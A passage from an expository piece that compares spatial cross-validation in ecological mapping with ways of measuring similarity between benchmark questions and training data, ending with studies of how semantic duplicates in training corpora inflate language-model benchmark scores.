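A random sample may require expeditions to places with no road, which ecologists often can't afford or get permission for. Wadoux and colleagues reply that researchers have collected such samples for some global maps. But a random sample can include only places and times that are open to measurement, so it can't test a prediction for the climate of 2080.

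### Two different true errors

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they compared their estimates with different true errors. Roberts and colleagues, like Mahoney and colleagues, used the error on new landscapes with no spatial connection to the training data. Wadoux and colleagues used the error across the region that the training data came from. Each side found that its preferred method better estimated the error it had chosen.

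Both sides accept part of this. Roberts and colleagues write that random cross-validation may be fair when a model will predict only for the places, periods and groups it was trained on. Mahoney and colleagues do not expect their findings to apply to map accuracy. Wadoux and colleagues are less accommodating, complaining that studies of spatial cross-validation claim to validate a model rather than a map but do not define the difference, and that Ploton and colleagues in fact assessed a map.

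This criticism is partly justified, since the low scores in central Africa cast doubt on published maps. How fair those scores were depends on how much of the mapped forest lies far from any measured plot, which neither a random split nor a 100 km buffer takes into account.

Researchers also disagree about which mistake is worse. Roberts and colleagues consider a slightly conservative test a minor problem compared with unwarranted confidence in a model. That is reasonable if the test is only slightly conservative, but the one in the Amazon experiment was more than that, and a score that low could lead a forest agency to discard a useful map.

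### Patchy data in the Baltic Sea

Most real datasets fall between these cases. The measurements come from the region to be mapped, but they are dense in some parts and missing in others. Stock (2025), in *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation*, examined such a case, the mapping of chlorophyll a in the Baltic Sea. Satellites can estimate this algal pigment from the colour of the water. The training measurements came from research cruises, which had gone wherever their own projects required.

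Stock kept the real locations and dates but replaced the measured values with synthetic ones that were known for the whole sea. Stock then drew whole cruises at random to make 1,426 usable datasets of 200 to 1,500 points, and trained three models on each: a straight-line formula based on a ratio of colours, a random forest that used the colours, and a second random forest that also used each point's coordinates. Stock calculated the true errors from more than 380,000 points across the sea and the whole period. The table shows the average percentage errors estimated by random folds, by the best of the automatically generated blocks, and by holding out natural subbasins of the Baltic, such as a gulf, one at a time.

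| Model | True error | Random folds | Best automatic blocks | Whole subbasins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40% | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| Random forest | 49% | 33% | 41% | 47% |
| Random forest with coordinates | 54% | 24% | 31% | 37% |

With random folds, the random forest with coordinates appeared to have by far the smallest error of the three models, although its true error was the largest. Holding out subbasins brought the estimates much closer to the true errors but still led to the wrong choice of model in more than half of the datasets. When Stock judged the models by root-mean-square error, the choice was wrong in more than 80% of the datasets, and holding out subbasins also overstated the errors of the two models other than the random forest with coordinates.

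Block size mattered most, while the shape of the blocks, the number of folds and the assignment of blocks to folds made little difference. Semivariograms did not help find the right size because they were still rising at 500 km. Correlograms, which plot the correlation between points against the distance between them, levelled off at 200–300 km, and blocks of about that size worked well.

Stock also uses these results to explain why some earlier studies, unlike others, found hardly any difference between random and blocked tests. One used blocks of only 75 km, and another sampled a small area evenly, so random test points were no closer to the training data than the rest of the map was. On this account, blocking matters when the data are patchy and the blocks are large enough to imitate the gaps.

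### Matching the distances met in use

Nearest-neighbour distance matching (Milà et al., 2022) aims to make the test resemble the model's actual job. It arranges the test so that the distances from test points to training data resemble the distances from the map's locations to training data. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024) developed a faster version for large datasets in *kNNDM CV*.

Both versions compare two curves. For any distance r, let G_map(r) be the share of the map's locations that have a training point within r, and let G_test(r) be the share of test points that have one within r during cross-validation. The mismatch is the area between the curves:

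W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr

Suppose every test point is 5 km from the nearest training point, while half of the map is 5 km away and the other half 45 km. Between 5 and 45 km, G_test is 1 and G_map is 0.5, so W is 0.5 × 40, or 20 km. The test is too easy, since it includes none of the remote half of the map. A buffer of 45 km around every test point would make it too hard by the same amount.

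The original version starts from leave-one-out validation. If test points have close neighbours in the training data more often than the map's locations do, it removes neighbours from the training data of some test points until the two have close neighbours about equally often. If the data are evenly spread, it removes almost nothing, and the result is ordinary leave-one-out validation.

Milà (2026), in *3. Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, shows this with weather and pollution data from Spain. The 195 temperature stations are well spread out, and R² is 0.91 with or without matching. The 124 stations for fine-particle pollution are concentrated in certain regions, and R² for pollution falls from 0.35 with ordinary leave-one-out to 0.19 with matching, although matching removes only about four stations per test on average. The example shows how much the choice of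 test matters, but it doesn't prove that 0.19 is right, because nobody knows the pollution map's true accuracy.

The faster version works with folds, and so needs far fewer models:

1. Check whether the training points are clustered relative to the map. If not, use random folds.
2. Otherwise, group the training points by location, trying up to 100 different numbers of groups.
3. For each number, merge the groups into the required number of folds, putting neighbouring groups into different folds.
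4. Compute W for each arrangement and keep the one with the lowest.

Dividing the data into a few large groups puts the test data far from the training data, while using many small groups comes close to a random split. The algorithm searches for a grouping between these extremes that suits the map. For 4,000 strongly clustered points, it cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested it on an artificial map of the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points in patterns from very regular to strongly clustered. Its estimates were reasonably accurate for every pattern. Random folds failed on clustered data, and ordinary spatial folds overstated the error in nearly every case. The team also scored the arrangements that the algorithm would have rejected. The larger W was, the worse the estimate tended to be, and W accounted for at least 60% of the variation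 in how far off the estimates were.

The method did less well in a second trial, which used forest biomass across Europe and 5,000 training points. W accounted for only 28% of the variation, and the matched test was still too optimistic for the most strongly clustered data. This can happen because the method can only divide existing points into folds. If parts of the map are farther from the data than any fold is from the rest, no division can reproduce that distance. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise users to inspect the two curves before trusting the score, and they agree with Wadoux and colleagues that a probability sample is always preferable if available.

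Matching geographic distances also doesn't account for other differences between locations. Two locations can be equally far from the nearest plot even though the plots represent one location's climate much better than the other's. The software Milà describes includes a version that matches distances between predictor values instead, but it was still experimental in July 2026. Both versions require the analyst to know beforehand where the model will make predictions. If the target area changes, the score may no longer hold, and if nobody can specify the area in advance, neither version can be used.

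## Measuring distance between pieces of text

Blocking, buffering and distance matching all rely on distances that ecologists can read off a map. Benchmark questions have no coordinates, so evaluators have to choose a substitute, and the substitutes disagree even about questions as simple as these:

- **Pencils:** Maria buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?
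- **Theatre:** A theatre has 6 rows of 12 seats, and 5 seats are broken. How many people can sit down?

The answer to both is 6 × 12 − 5 = 67, and a pupil who can do one can probably do the other. In a decoy, used for comparison, Maria gives away 5 boxes instead of 5 pencils. This changes only one word of the pencil question, but the calculation becomes (6 − 5) × 12 = 12.

### Shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of different n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams found in either. The pencil and theatre questions each contain 18 two-word sequences and share only "of 12" and "how many", so their similarity is 2/34, or 0.06. The pencil question and its decoy share 16 of 20, which gives 0.80. By this measure, the decoy is much closer to the pencil question than the theatre question is, even though the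 theatre question uses the same calculation and the decoy uses a different one.

Comparing every test question with billions of documents in this way would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It assigns a pseudo-random number to every n-gram and keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every n-gram in the combined list is equally likely to get the smallest number, so the chance that two texts have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity. With 100 different random numberings, the pencil question should match the theatre question about 6 times and the decoy about 80 times. MinHash quickly finds exact and lightly edited copies, but it misses the same paraphrases as full n-gram comparison.

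In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how often comparing words fails to show whether two questions ask the same thing. They built 255 sets of questions about biology, economics, history and popular culture. Each set has a reference question, two paraphrases with the same answer, and two lookalikes that reuse its words but have a different answer. If the reference question asks what process converts glucose into energy in cells, a lookalike asks what process stores glucose in cells. Comparing two-word sequences matched 4.5% of the paraphrases and 54% of the lookalikes to their reference questions.

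### Embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often about a thousand of them, and its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two lists a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, treated as an arrow in space. The result is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting this result from 1 gives the cosine distance.

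Evaluators also need the distance from a test question to a whole training set. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses the average cosine distance to the 100 nearest training items. This average describes the neighbourhood, but a single duplicate of the test question barely changes it. If one training item is identical to the test question and the next 99 are at a distance of 0.50, the average is 0.495. Ecologists use the distance to the single nearest item, which in this case is zero.

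Embeddings recognise paraphrases much better than word overlap does. In the test by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a small embedding model called MiniLM identified 54% of the paraphrases and mistook 21% of the lookalikes for paraphrases. A much larger model, gte-Qwen2, did worse, identifying 27% of the paraphrases and mistaking 34% of the lookalikes.

An embedding model would probably still place the pencil question closer to its decoy than to the theatre question. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) describes a similar experiment with short statements about the work done by an idealised heat engine. Each correct statement had three flawed variants with nearly the same wording, and the embeddings grouped it with those variants rather than with the other correct statements.

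Embedding models can also miss differences between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 widely used models on financial text and found that they generally captured numerical details poorly, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. This partly helps with the pencil question, because changing the box size from 12 to 15 would leave the method unchanged. It hurts if the question is whether Maria has enough pencils left for a class of 60 or a class of 70.

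Cosine similarity also has no fixed unit. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) reports that the median similarity between two texts ranged from 0.25 to 0.59, depending on the collection and the embedding model. A value of 0.50 can therefore be unusually high in one collection and below the median in another. Subtracting the collection's average embedding from each text's embedding brings the median to about zero, but the similarities then depend on which texts are in the collection.

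### Origins and methods

Evaluators can also ignore the wording and use what they know about each question's history, or about how to solve it.

| Measure | When the pencil and theatre questions count as close | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared template or source | One worksheet generator produced both by filling in blanks | The same exercise from two unconnected authors |
| Shared descent | Someone wrote one by rewriting the other, or both by rewriting an older question | Exercises that people invented independently |
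| Date of writing | Both date from the same period | A new question with an old solution |
| Solution method | Always, since both need a multiplication and then a subtraction | Help from remembered wording or facts |

Shared templates matter partly because of format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that using a language model to mark the answers was a better predictor of similar results than measuring the same concept. Prompts from a shared template also tend to have similar wording. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts from Garak, a tool that attacks models with many variations on known tricks, and used each group to predict how often its prompts would succeed. Grouping by word counts worked about as well as grouping by embeddings, and both predicted better than treating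 every prompt as separate.

Benchmarks' shared origins can be visible in their text even if nobody has recorded them. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ranked 35 benchmarks using only embeddings of their questions and answers. They started with the most representative benchmark, then repeatedly added the one that best covered what was still missing. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, came first, while its successor MMLU-Pro came 25th despite being the second largest. The 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, came 8th and the 2024 edition 34th. This method shows which benchmarks are related, but not which questions were derived from which.

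A question written after a training corpus was collected cannot have been copied into it, but the corpus may still contain similar questions. Textbooks have contained exercises like the theatre question for generations, so even a version written today would resemble older material.

For arithmetic, solution method is the closest to what we want to compare, but it is also the hardest to measure. *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Strategies* (2026) used students' algebra and found that embeddings of the expressions they wrote clustered by problem, while embeddings of the change from one expression to the next clustered by type of operation. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) used a language model to score pairs of test items separately for structure and for meaning, and the scores overlapped only partly with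 word overlap and cosine similarity. With either approach, somebody has to decide how finely to divide the methods. A category like "multiply, then subtract" covers a good part of primary-school arithmetic, and a model trained without any such problems would be missing a basic skill.

### Do similar questions get similar results?

A measure of distance is useful for validation only if a model's results on nearby questions tend to agree, as biomass measurements from neighbouring plots do. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this directly, in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They ran between 8 and 14 models on each of four benchmarks: ANLI (whether a statement follows from a passage), HellaSwag (which ending fits a description), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CNN/Daily Mail (summaries of news articles).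 The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

For each question, they listed every model's result in a performance vector. With four models, (1, 1, 0, 1) means that only the third got the question wrong. They then measured how similar the vectors were and compared this with the similarity after shuffling each model's results among the questions. Shuffling keeps each model's overall score but breaks any connection between questions.

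The overall distribution of similarities differed significantly from the shuffled one on all three multiple-choice benchmarks, and the summaries also showed a significant correlation. The tests on particular averages and percentiles gave mixed results, and 11 of the 27 were far from significant. Three of those 11 could not have been significant because they used the average share of models with the same result on both questions, taken over all pairs of questions. That average depends only on the models' overall scores, which shuffling does not change.

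Differences in difficulty could also explain why the real vectors are more alike than the shuffled ones. Some questions may be harder than others for every model, and shuffling each model's results separately removes that pattern.

Ailem and colleagues next tested how the weighting of questions affects results. They grouped questions with similar performance vectors, then either changed the weights within the groups or kept only one question from each. Some models moved by as many as five places in a ranking of up to 14. With 100,000 sets of random weights, scores shifted by up to 10% on the multiple-choice benchmarks and up to 3% on the summaries, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places about half the time.

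The 10% shift is weak evidence of related questions, because random weights would produce a similar shift even if no questions were related. For n unrelated questions and an accuracy of p, the standard deviation of a randomly weighted score is √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)). With 1,200 questions and 70% accuracy, this is 1.3 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws would each be nearly 6 points from the ordinary score.

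Ailem and colleagues also tested whether questions with similar embeddings had similar performance vectors. They found a significant relationship for the news summaries, but not for the questions in the other three benchmarks. ANLI also includes notes in which the people who wrote its questions explain why a model got each one wrong. One writer suggested that the model "might not know math". Similarity between these notes did predict similar performance. Ailem and colleagues concluded that similar performance probably has more to do with shared failure points than with shared meaning. On this view, the pencil and theatre questions belong together because a model that can't combine multiplication with subtraction fails both. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a single benchmark, whose notes described the mistakes of earlier models.

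*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It used a standard statistical model that assumes answers to different questions are unrelated once ability is accounted for, and the fit was acceptable or good on all five benchmarks. This suggests that much of the apparent connection between questions is just general ability and difficulty. However, a good overall fit doesn't rule out small groups of closely related questions. If a benchmark had 1,000 questions in 100 groups of ten, every question would have nine close relatives, but only 0.9% of all question pairs would be in the same group.

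### Evidence from newer models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) plots which questions five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got right or wrong together. The plots show clear blocks of questions, but five models are too few for this to mean much. Five models can split between right and wrong answers on a question in only 30 ways, so many questions will match by chance. The plots also show only the questions with the highest and lowest average covariance.

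In their main experiment, which is more informative, they marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 1% of the questions in each of nine datasets, then estimated its overall error rate by using similarity between questions to fill in the rest. In all nine, the estimates were better when similarity was based on other models' results than when it was based on question embeddings. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps of reasoning, the estimate was off by 1.1 percentage points using other models' results and 12.8 using embeddings. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the errors were closer, at 1.3 and 1.8 points. Other models' results also reflect how hard each question is, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, but it is consistent with the conclusion that Ailem and colleagues reached.

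Huang and colleagues also tried combining the embedding of each question with an embedding of the model's written reasoning. This reduced the error on six of seven datasets (for example, from 12.8 to 7.1 points on StrategyQA) but increased it from 8.0 to 10.4 points on MMLU law questions. A reasoning trace is a rough record of the solution method, so it may contain information that the question's wording lacks.

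Question embeddings can help predict results. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) examined systems that choose which language model should answer a query. Looking up how the models had done on the nearest known queries ranked them about as well as trained routers did. On one benchmark, this method scored 0.768 and the trained routers scored 0.762 to 0.772. Some of this success must come from a few models being better at nearly everything. Yao and colleagues used embeddings to choose 80 representative questions from more than 61,000. Their estimates of 18 models' overall scores had an average relative error of 5.0%, compared with 8.4% when the questions were chosen at random. But their method deliberately spread its choices across benchmarks, which may account for much of the improvement.

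### A semivariogram for a benchmark

The semivariogram that ecologists use to find the autocorrelation range also works for a benchmark. Let z be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The squared difference in z between two questions is then 1 if their results differ and 0 if they match, so the semivariance is half the share of pairs whose results differ.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 70%. It gets exactly one of two unrelated questions right 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The semivariance of unrelated pairs, called the sill, is half that, or 0.21. If the results for close pairs differ only 10% of the time, their semivariance is 0.05, and the implied correlation between their results is 1 − 0.05/0.21 = 0.76. The table extends this example with invented figures.

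| Cosine distance between two questions | Pairs that disagree | Semivariance | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 38% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Over 0.4 | 42% | 0.21 | 0 |

The autocorrelation range here is a cosine distance of about 0.4. If the curve were flat at 0.21, the distance measure would not help predict which questions the model gets right together, and blocks based on it would be no better than random folds.

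Real curves seldom start at zero. *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?* (2024), which applies the method to dialects, describes the starting height, or "nugget", as measurement error or variation over very short distances. Benchmarks have a nugget too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing questions changed models' scores, so a model must sometimes get a question right in one wording and wrong in another.

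The calculation also assumes that accuracy is the same at every distance. If the close pairs are easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, its results on two unrelated questions would disagree only 18% of the time. A disagreement rate of 10% would then imply a correlation of 0.44, not 0.76. Anyone drawing such a curve should therefore check the accuracy within each band of distances.

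### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

With cosine distance, unlike physical distance, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. If three embeddings point at 0°, 45° and 90°, the outer two are at a distance of 1 from each other, but each is only 0.29 from the middle one, so the detour adds up to 0.59. A chain of small steps can therefore connect two quite different questions, which makes it harder to draw a boundary around a group. Using the angle itself as the distance solves this problem, but evaluators still have to choose an embedding model. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that the kind of similarity a model learns depends on what its developers trained it to do.

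Unlike the distance between two plots of land, the distance between two questions can depend on which language model is being tested. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the probabilities that the model under test gives to possible next words. This identified 78% of their paraphrases and only 2% of the lookalikes, though the test favored this method because paraphrases had the same answer and lookalikes had a different one. The distances also varied by model. Even within one model family, the correlation between two models' distances averaged only 0.58, and for Gemma models on StrategyQA it was 0.04. Distances based on right and wrong answers also depend on the models used. When Yao and colleagues changed which models supplied the answers, the correlation between the old and new distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.92 across benchmarks.

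Text similarity can also miss a clear relationship. *semanticfa* (2026) compares the wording of a 50-item questionnaire with the responses of 874,434 people. Across all pairs of items, text similarity correlated at 0.46 with how closely the responses went together. But pairs that measure the same trait in opposite directions had no higher text similarity than pairs about different traits, even though people's answers to them had an average correlation of −0.34.

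A map also has a definite area in which every point is a real place, whereas most points in an embedding space correspond to no text. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* reports that randomly chosen directions are far from every text in a collection, including future texts. We therefore can't define a target population by spreading points evenly through the space, as an ecologist can with a map. Instead, we need a sample of the questions people will actually ask.

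The most serious difference is in the training data. A forest plot has a biomass whether it is in the training set or the test set, so one semivariogram describes both how similar test plots are to each other and how much a nearby training plot helps predict a test plot. In a benchmark, the value is whether the model answered a question correctly, and a web page in the training corpus has no such value. A range of 0.4 between test questions therefore doesn't show that training text within 0.4 of a question helps the model answer it, and text that is merely similar may not help at all. Researchers have to test this by varying the training data and seeing whether the score changes.

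## Training data close to test questions and capability scores

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, tested how much training on text close to the test questions can raise a model's score. They had a language model reword every question in three popular benchmarks until a standard filter no longer matched it to the original, then trained small open models on the reworded versions. In one arithmetic problem, ducks that lay 16 eggs a day became ducks that produce 16 eggs a day, with the same numbers and answer.

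After training on data close to the test questions, Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Its programming version rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

These models were trained on rewordings of the test questions and then tested on the originals. The experiment shows that a model can carry an answer over from one wording to another. It doesn't establish how much a few stray rewordings matter in a corpus of billions of documents, or whether they help with benchmark questions that were not reworded in the training data.

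Yang and colleagues also searched real training sets and found that some widely used ones overlapped with 8–18% of HumanEval. Such overlaps can arise by accident. For example, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5 contained rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval.

### Searching the Olmo 3 corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues examined both open questions in a paper revised in November 2026. They use "soft contamination" to mean training on semantic duplicates of test items rather than word-for-word copies. They looked for it in Olmo 3, whose training data are public.

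They embedded a 1% sample of the text from Olmo 3's main training run and all the data from the later stages that turn the raw model into an assistant. The later data consisted of two million prompts with replies, 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies, and 169,000 problems for reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. This gave about 350 million texts to compare with each test question. They picked out texts with high cosine similarity to the question and asked another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether each one was a duplicate.

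Gemini found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the corpus contains one in another programming language. In a pair that looks less alike, the exercise is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, a solution to the training problem also solves the exercise. Pairs that share an algorithm but have different problem statements made up 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP duplicates, while near-verbatim restatements made up 15% and 2%, respectively.

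The 76% figure depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. Under the instructions for the final round of judging, a training problem counted if it gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, even if it didn't solve it. The figure also depends on how many candidates the judge sees. 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate when the team counted only the closest training text for each, and 77.5% did when it counted the closest 100.

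Because each problem has so many candidates, even rare mistakes can produce many false duplicates. If each problem had 100 unrelated candidates, a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs would find at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. When the team checked Gemini's judgments against human labels, most of the errors were missed duplicates, but the CodeForces check included only 23 unrelated pairs. The MBPP result is more reliable because the single closest text was a duplicate for 90% of the exercises.

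A duplicate in the corpus may also be of little use because its code is wrong or too slow. The sphere function has a bug because its programming language rounds 4/3 down to 1. For a CodeForces problem about splitting strings of up to 200,000 characters, the training reply tries every substring. There can be 20 billion, so the program would run out of time.

### What the filters miss

Developers normally filter their training data to remove copies of test items, a step called decontamination. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published accounts of nine model releases, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method they describe compares strings, often by looking for a shared run of 10 to 20 words. The account for Gemini 2.5 also mentions a semantic filter but gives no details.

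When the team applied standard filters to the duplicate pairs it had found, no filter removed more than 6.5% of them. This isn't surprising, since two problems with the same algorithm but different stories may not share even five words in a row. The figure probably understates how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered their data and may have removed the pairs that are easiest to catch.

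But the developers also missed some exact copies. They report a score on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, and the reinforcement-learning data contained 49.5% of its puzzles along with their solutions. The share was at least 70% for grids of four by four or larger. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, which Spiesberger and colleagues attribute to the copies. If they are right, the effect was small given that about half the benchmark was in the training data.

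Some developers now check more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items using string matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. This involved about five million pairs, while the same check on a full web corpus would involve trillions.

### Training on half of a benchmark

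To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it a little further) on copies or duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on both halves and on a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability.

The team used 250 murder mysteries from the benchmark MuSR, long stories in which the reader must work out which of two suspects is guilty. A program builds each story from a tree of facts, so the team could make a duplicate by writing a new story from the same tree. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the exercises and had Claude Opus 4.5 write new solutions. The table shows the main results as percentages of correct answers. A dash means there was no seen half or no control score.

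| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
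| ZebraLogic | Shuffled, substituted and reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | New solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3's accuracy rose by about 20 points, and by almost exactly as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones. The model had evidently become better at this kind of mystery rather than just memorising the answers, but its score on the control, a set of detective puzzles called True Detective, didn't change. Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalization" when a gain extends to new items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

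Part of the gain came from the worked reasoning that a stronger model had written for the training examples. In a separate comparison using exact copies, Olmo 3 reached 87.1% with reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with reasoning by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped Olmo 3, and the most heavily altered ones lowered its score by more than 8 points. The team suspects that the changes made the puzzles and their worked reasoning too different from the test. ZebraLogic was also poorly suited to this experiment, since many of its "unseen" puzzles were already in the model's training data.

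On MBPP, training on the new solutions raised scores on the unseen half by 7.2 points, but scores on the control, HumanEval, rose by 11.7. This looks more like a general improvement in programming than shallow generalization. It may be because Claude had to put an explanatory comment above every line of its solutions, which could have taught Olmo 3 to explain each step as it writes. Both gains have standard errors of about 5 points, so neither is very certain.

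The True Detective result is also weak evidence. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on that benchmark, and a moderate improvement in a model may not raise its score on a test that is much too hard for it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

### Why a random half is not a clean holdout

The MuSR result resembles what Ploton and colleagues found in central Africa, where the forest model did well at randomly held-out locations but poorly on whole held-out clusters. True Detective is more like a held-out cluster, while the unseen mysteries are like the randomly held-out locations because they come from the same generator as the seen ones, with two suspects each and the same kinds of clue about means, motive and opportunity.

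A developer could therefore remove every trace of 125 mysteries from the training data and still get an inflated score on them, because duplicates of the other 125 remain. Benchmark organisers face the same problem if they publish a random half of their questions and keep the rest secret. Models can't look up the answers to the secret questions, but they can learn the shared template from the public ones. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan found that this kind of leakage, with samples from a common source on both sides of a split, was among the most prevalent in the fields they surveyed.

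The comparison with forests is inexact because the forest model predicted a location's biomass by copying its neighbours, while knowing the murderer's name in one story doesn't help with the next. Olmo 3 must have learned a method that works for these stories, so 87% is a fair estimate of how it would do on new mysteries from the same generator. As a measure of reasoning about long stories in general, the score is too high if the improvement doesn't extend beyond the template.

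Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the corpus texts with the highest cosine similarity to the test items, excluding true duplicates, and accuracy hardly changed on MuSR and MBPP. They conclude that topic similarity alone doesn't explain the gains. But the corpus had nothing very close to MuSR, and even the best matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The unseen mysteries had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data either, yet training on different mysteries from the same generator, which are also similar non-duplicates, raised the score on them by 20 points. A shared template therefore seems to matter more for MuSR than whether any training item duplicates the test item, and filtering out every semantic duplicate of the unseen mysteries would not have changed the gain.

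### A more realistic dose

Fine-tuning a model only on murder mysteries is still artificial, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried mixing the duplicates with ordinary data. From their search for MBPP duplicates, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given exercise. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. One comparison run used only ordinary examples, and another used 500 exact copies instead of the duplicates. The table gives accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data.

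| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points compared with training on ordinary data. Each story has two suspects, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. All three models started at or slightly above that level, and much of what they learned may just have been how to approach the task.

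The evidence is stronger for Alibaba's two Qwen models, which already scored higher with duplicates than without after five passes. At that point, Olmo 3 scored 56.5% with duplicates and 57.4% without. Between the fifth and tenth passes, its run with duplicates gained 6 points and its ordinary run lost 6, so half of the final gap comes from the ordinary run falling back to chance. The p-value for that gap is 0.037, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if duplicates made no difference.

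The duplication rate is realistic only in a limited sense. It comes from beginners' programming exercises, which people often rewrite, whereas the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's later training data. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the examples. The runs show what could happen to MuSR scores if such stories became as common in training data as simple Python exercises are.

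Semantic duplicates are also harder to notice than exact copies. After training on exact copies, the Qwen models solved 99–100% of the seen mysteries but only 66% and 75% of the unseen ones, and anyone who compared the two halves would suspect memorisation. After training on semantic duplicates, the models scored about as high on the unseen mysteries as they had after training on exact copies, but their scores on the two halves differed by less than 5 points.

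### Training on the test task

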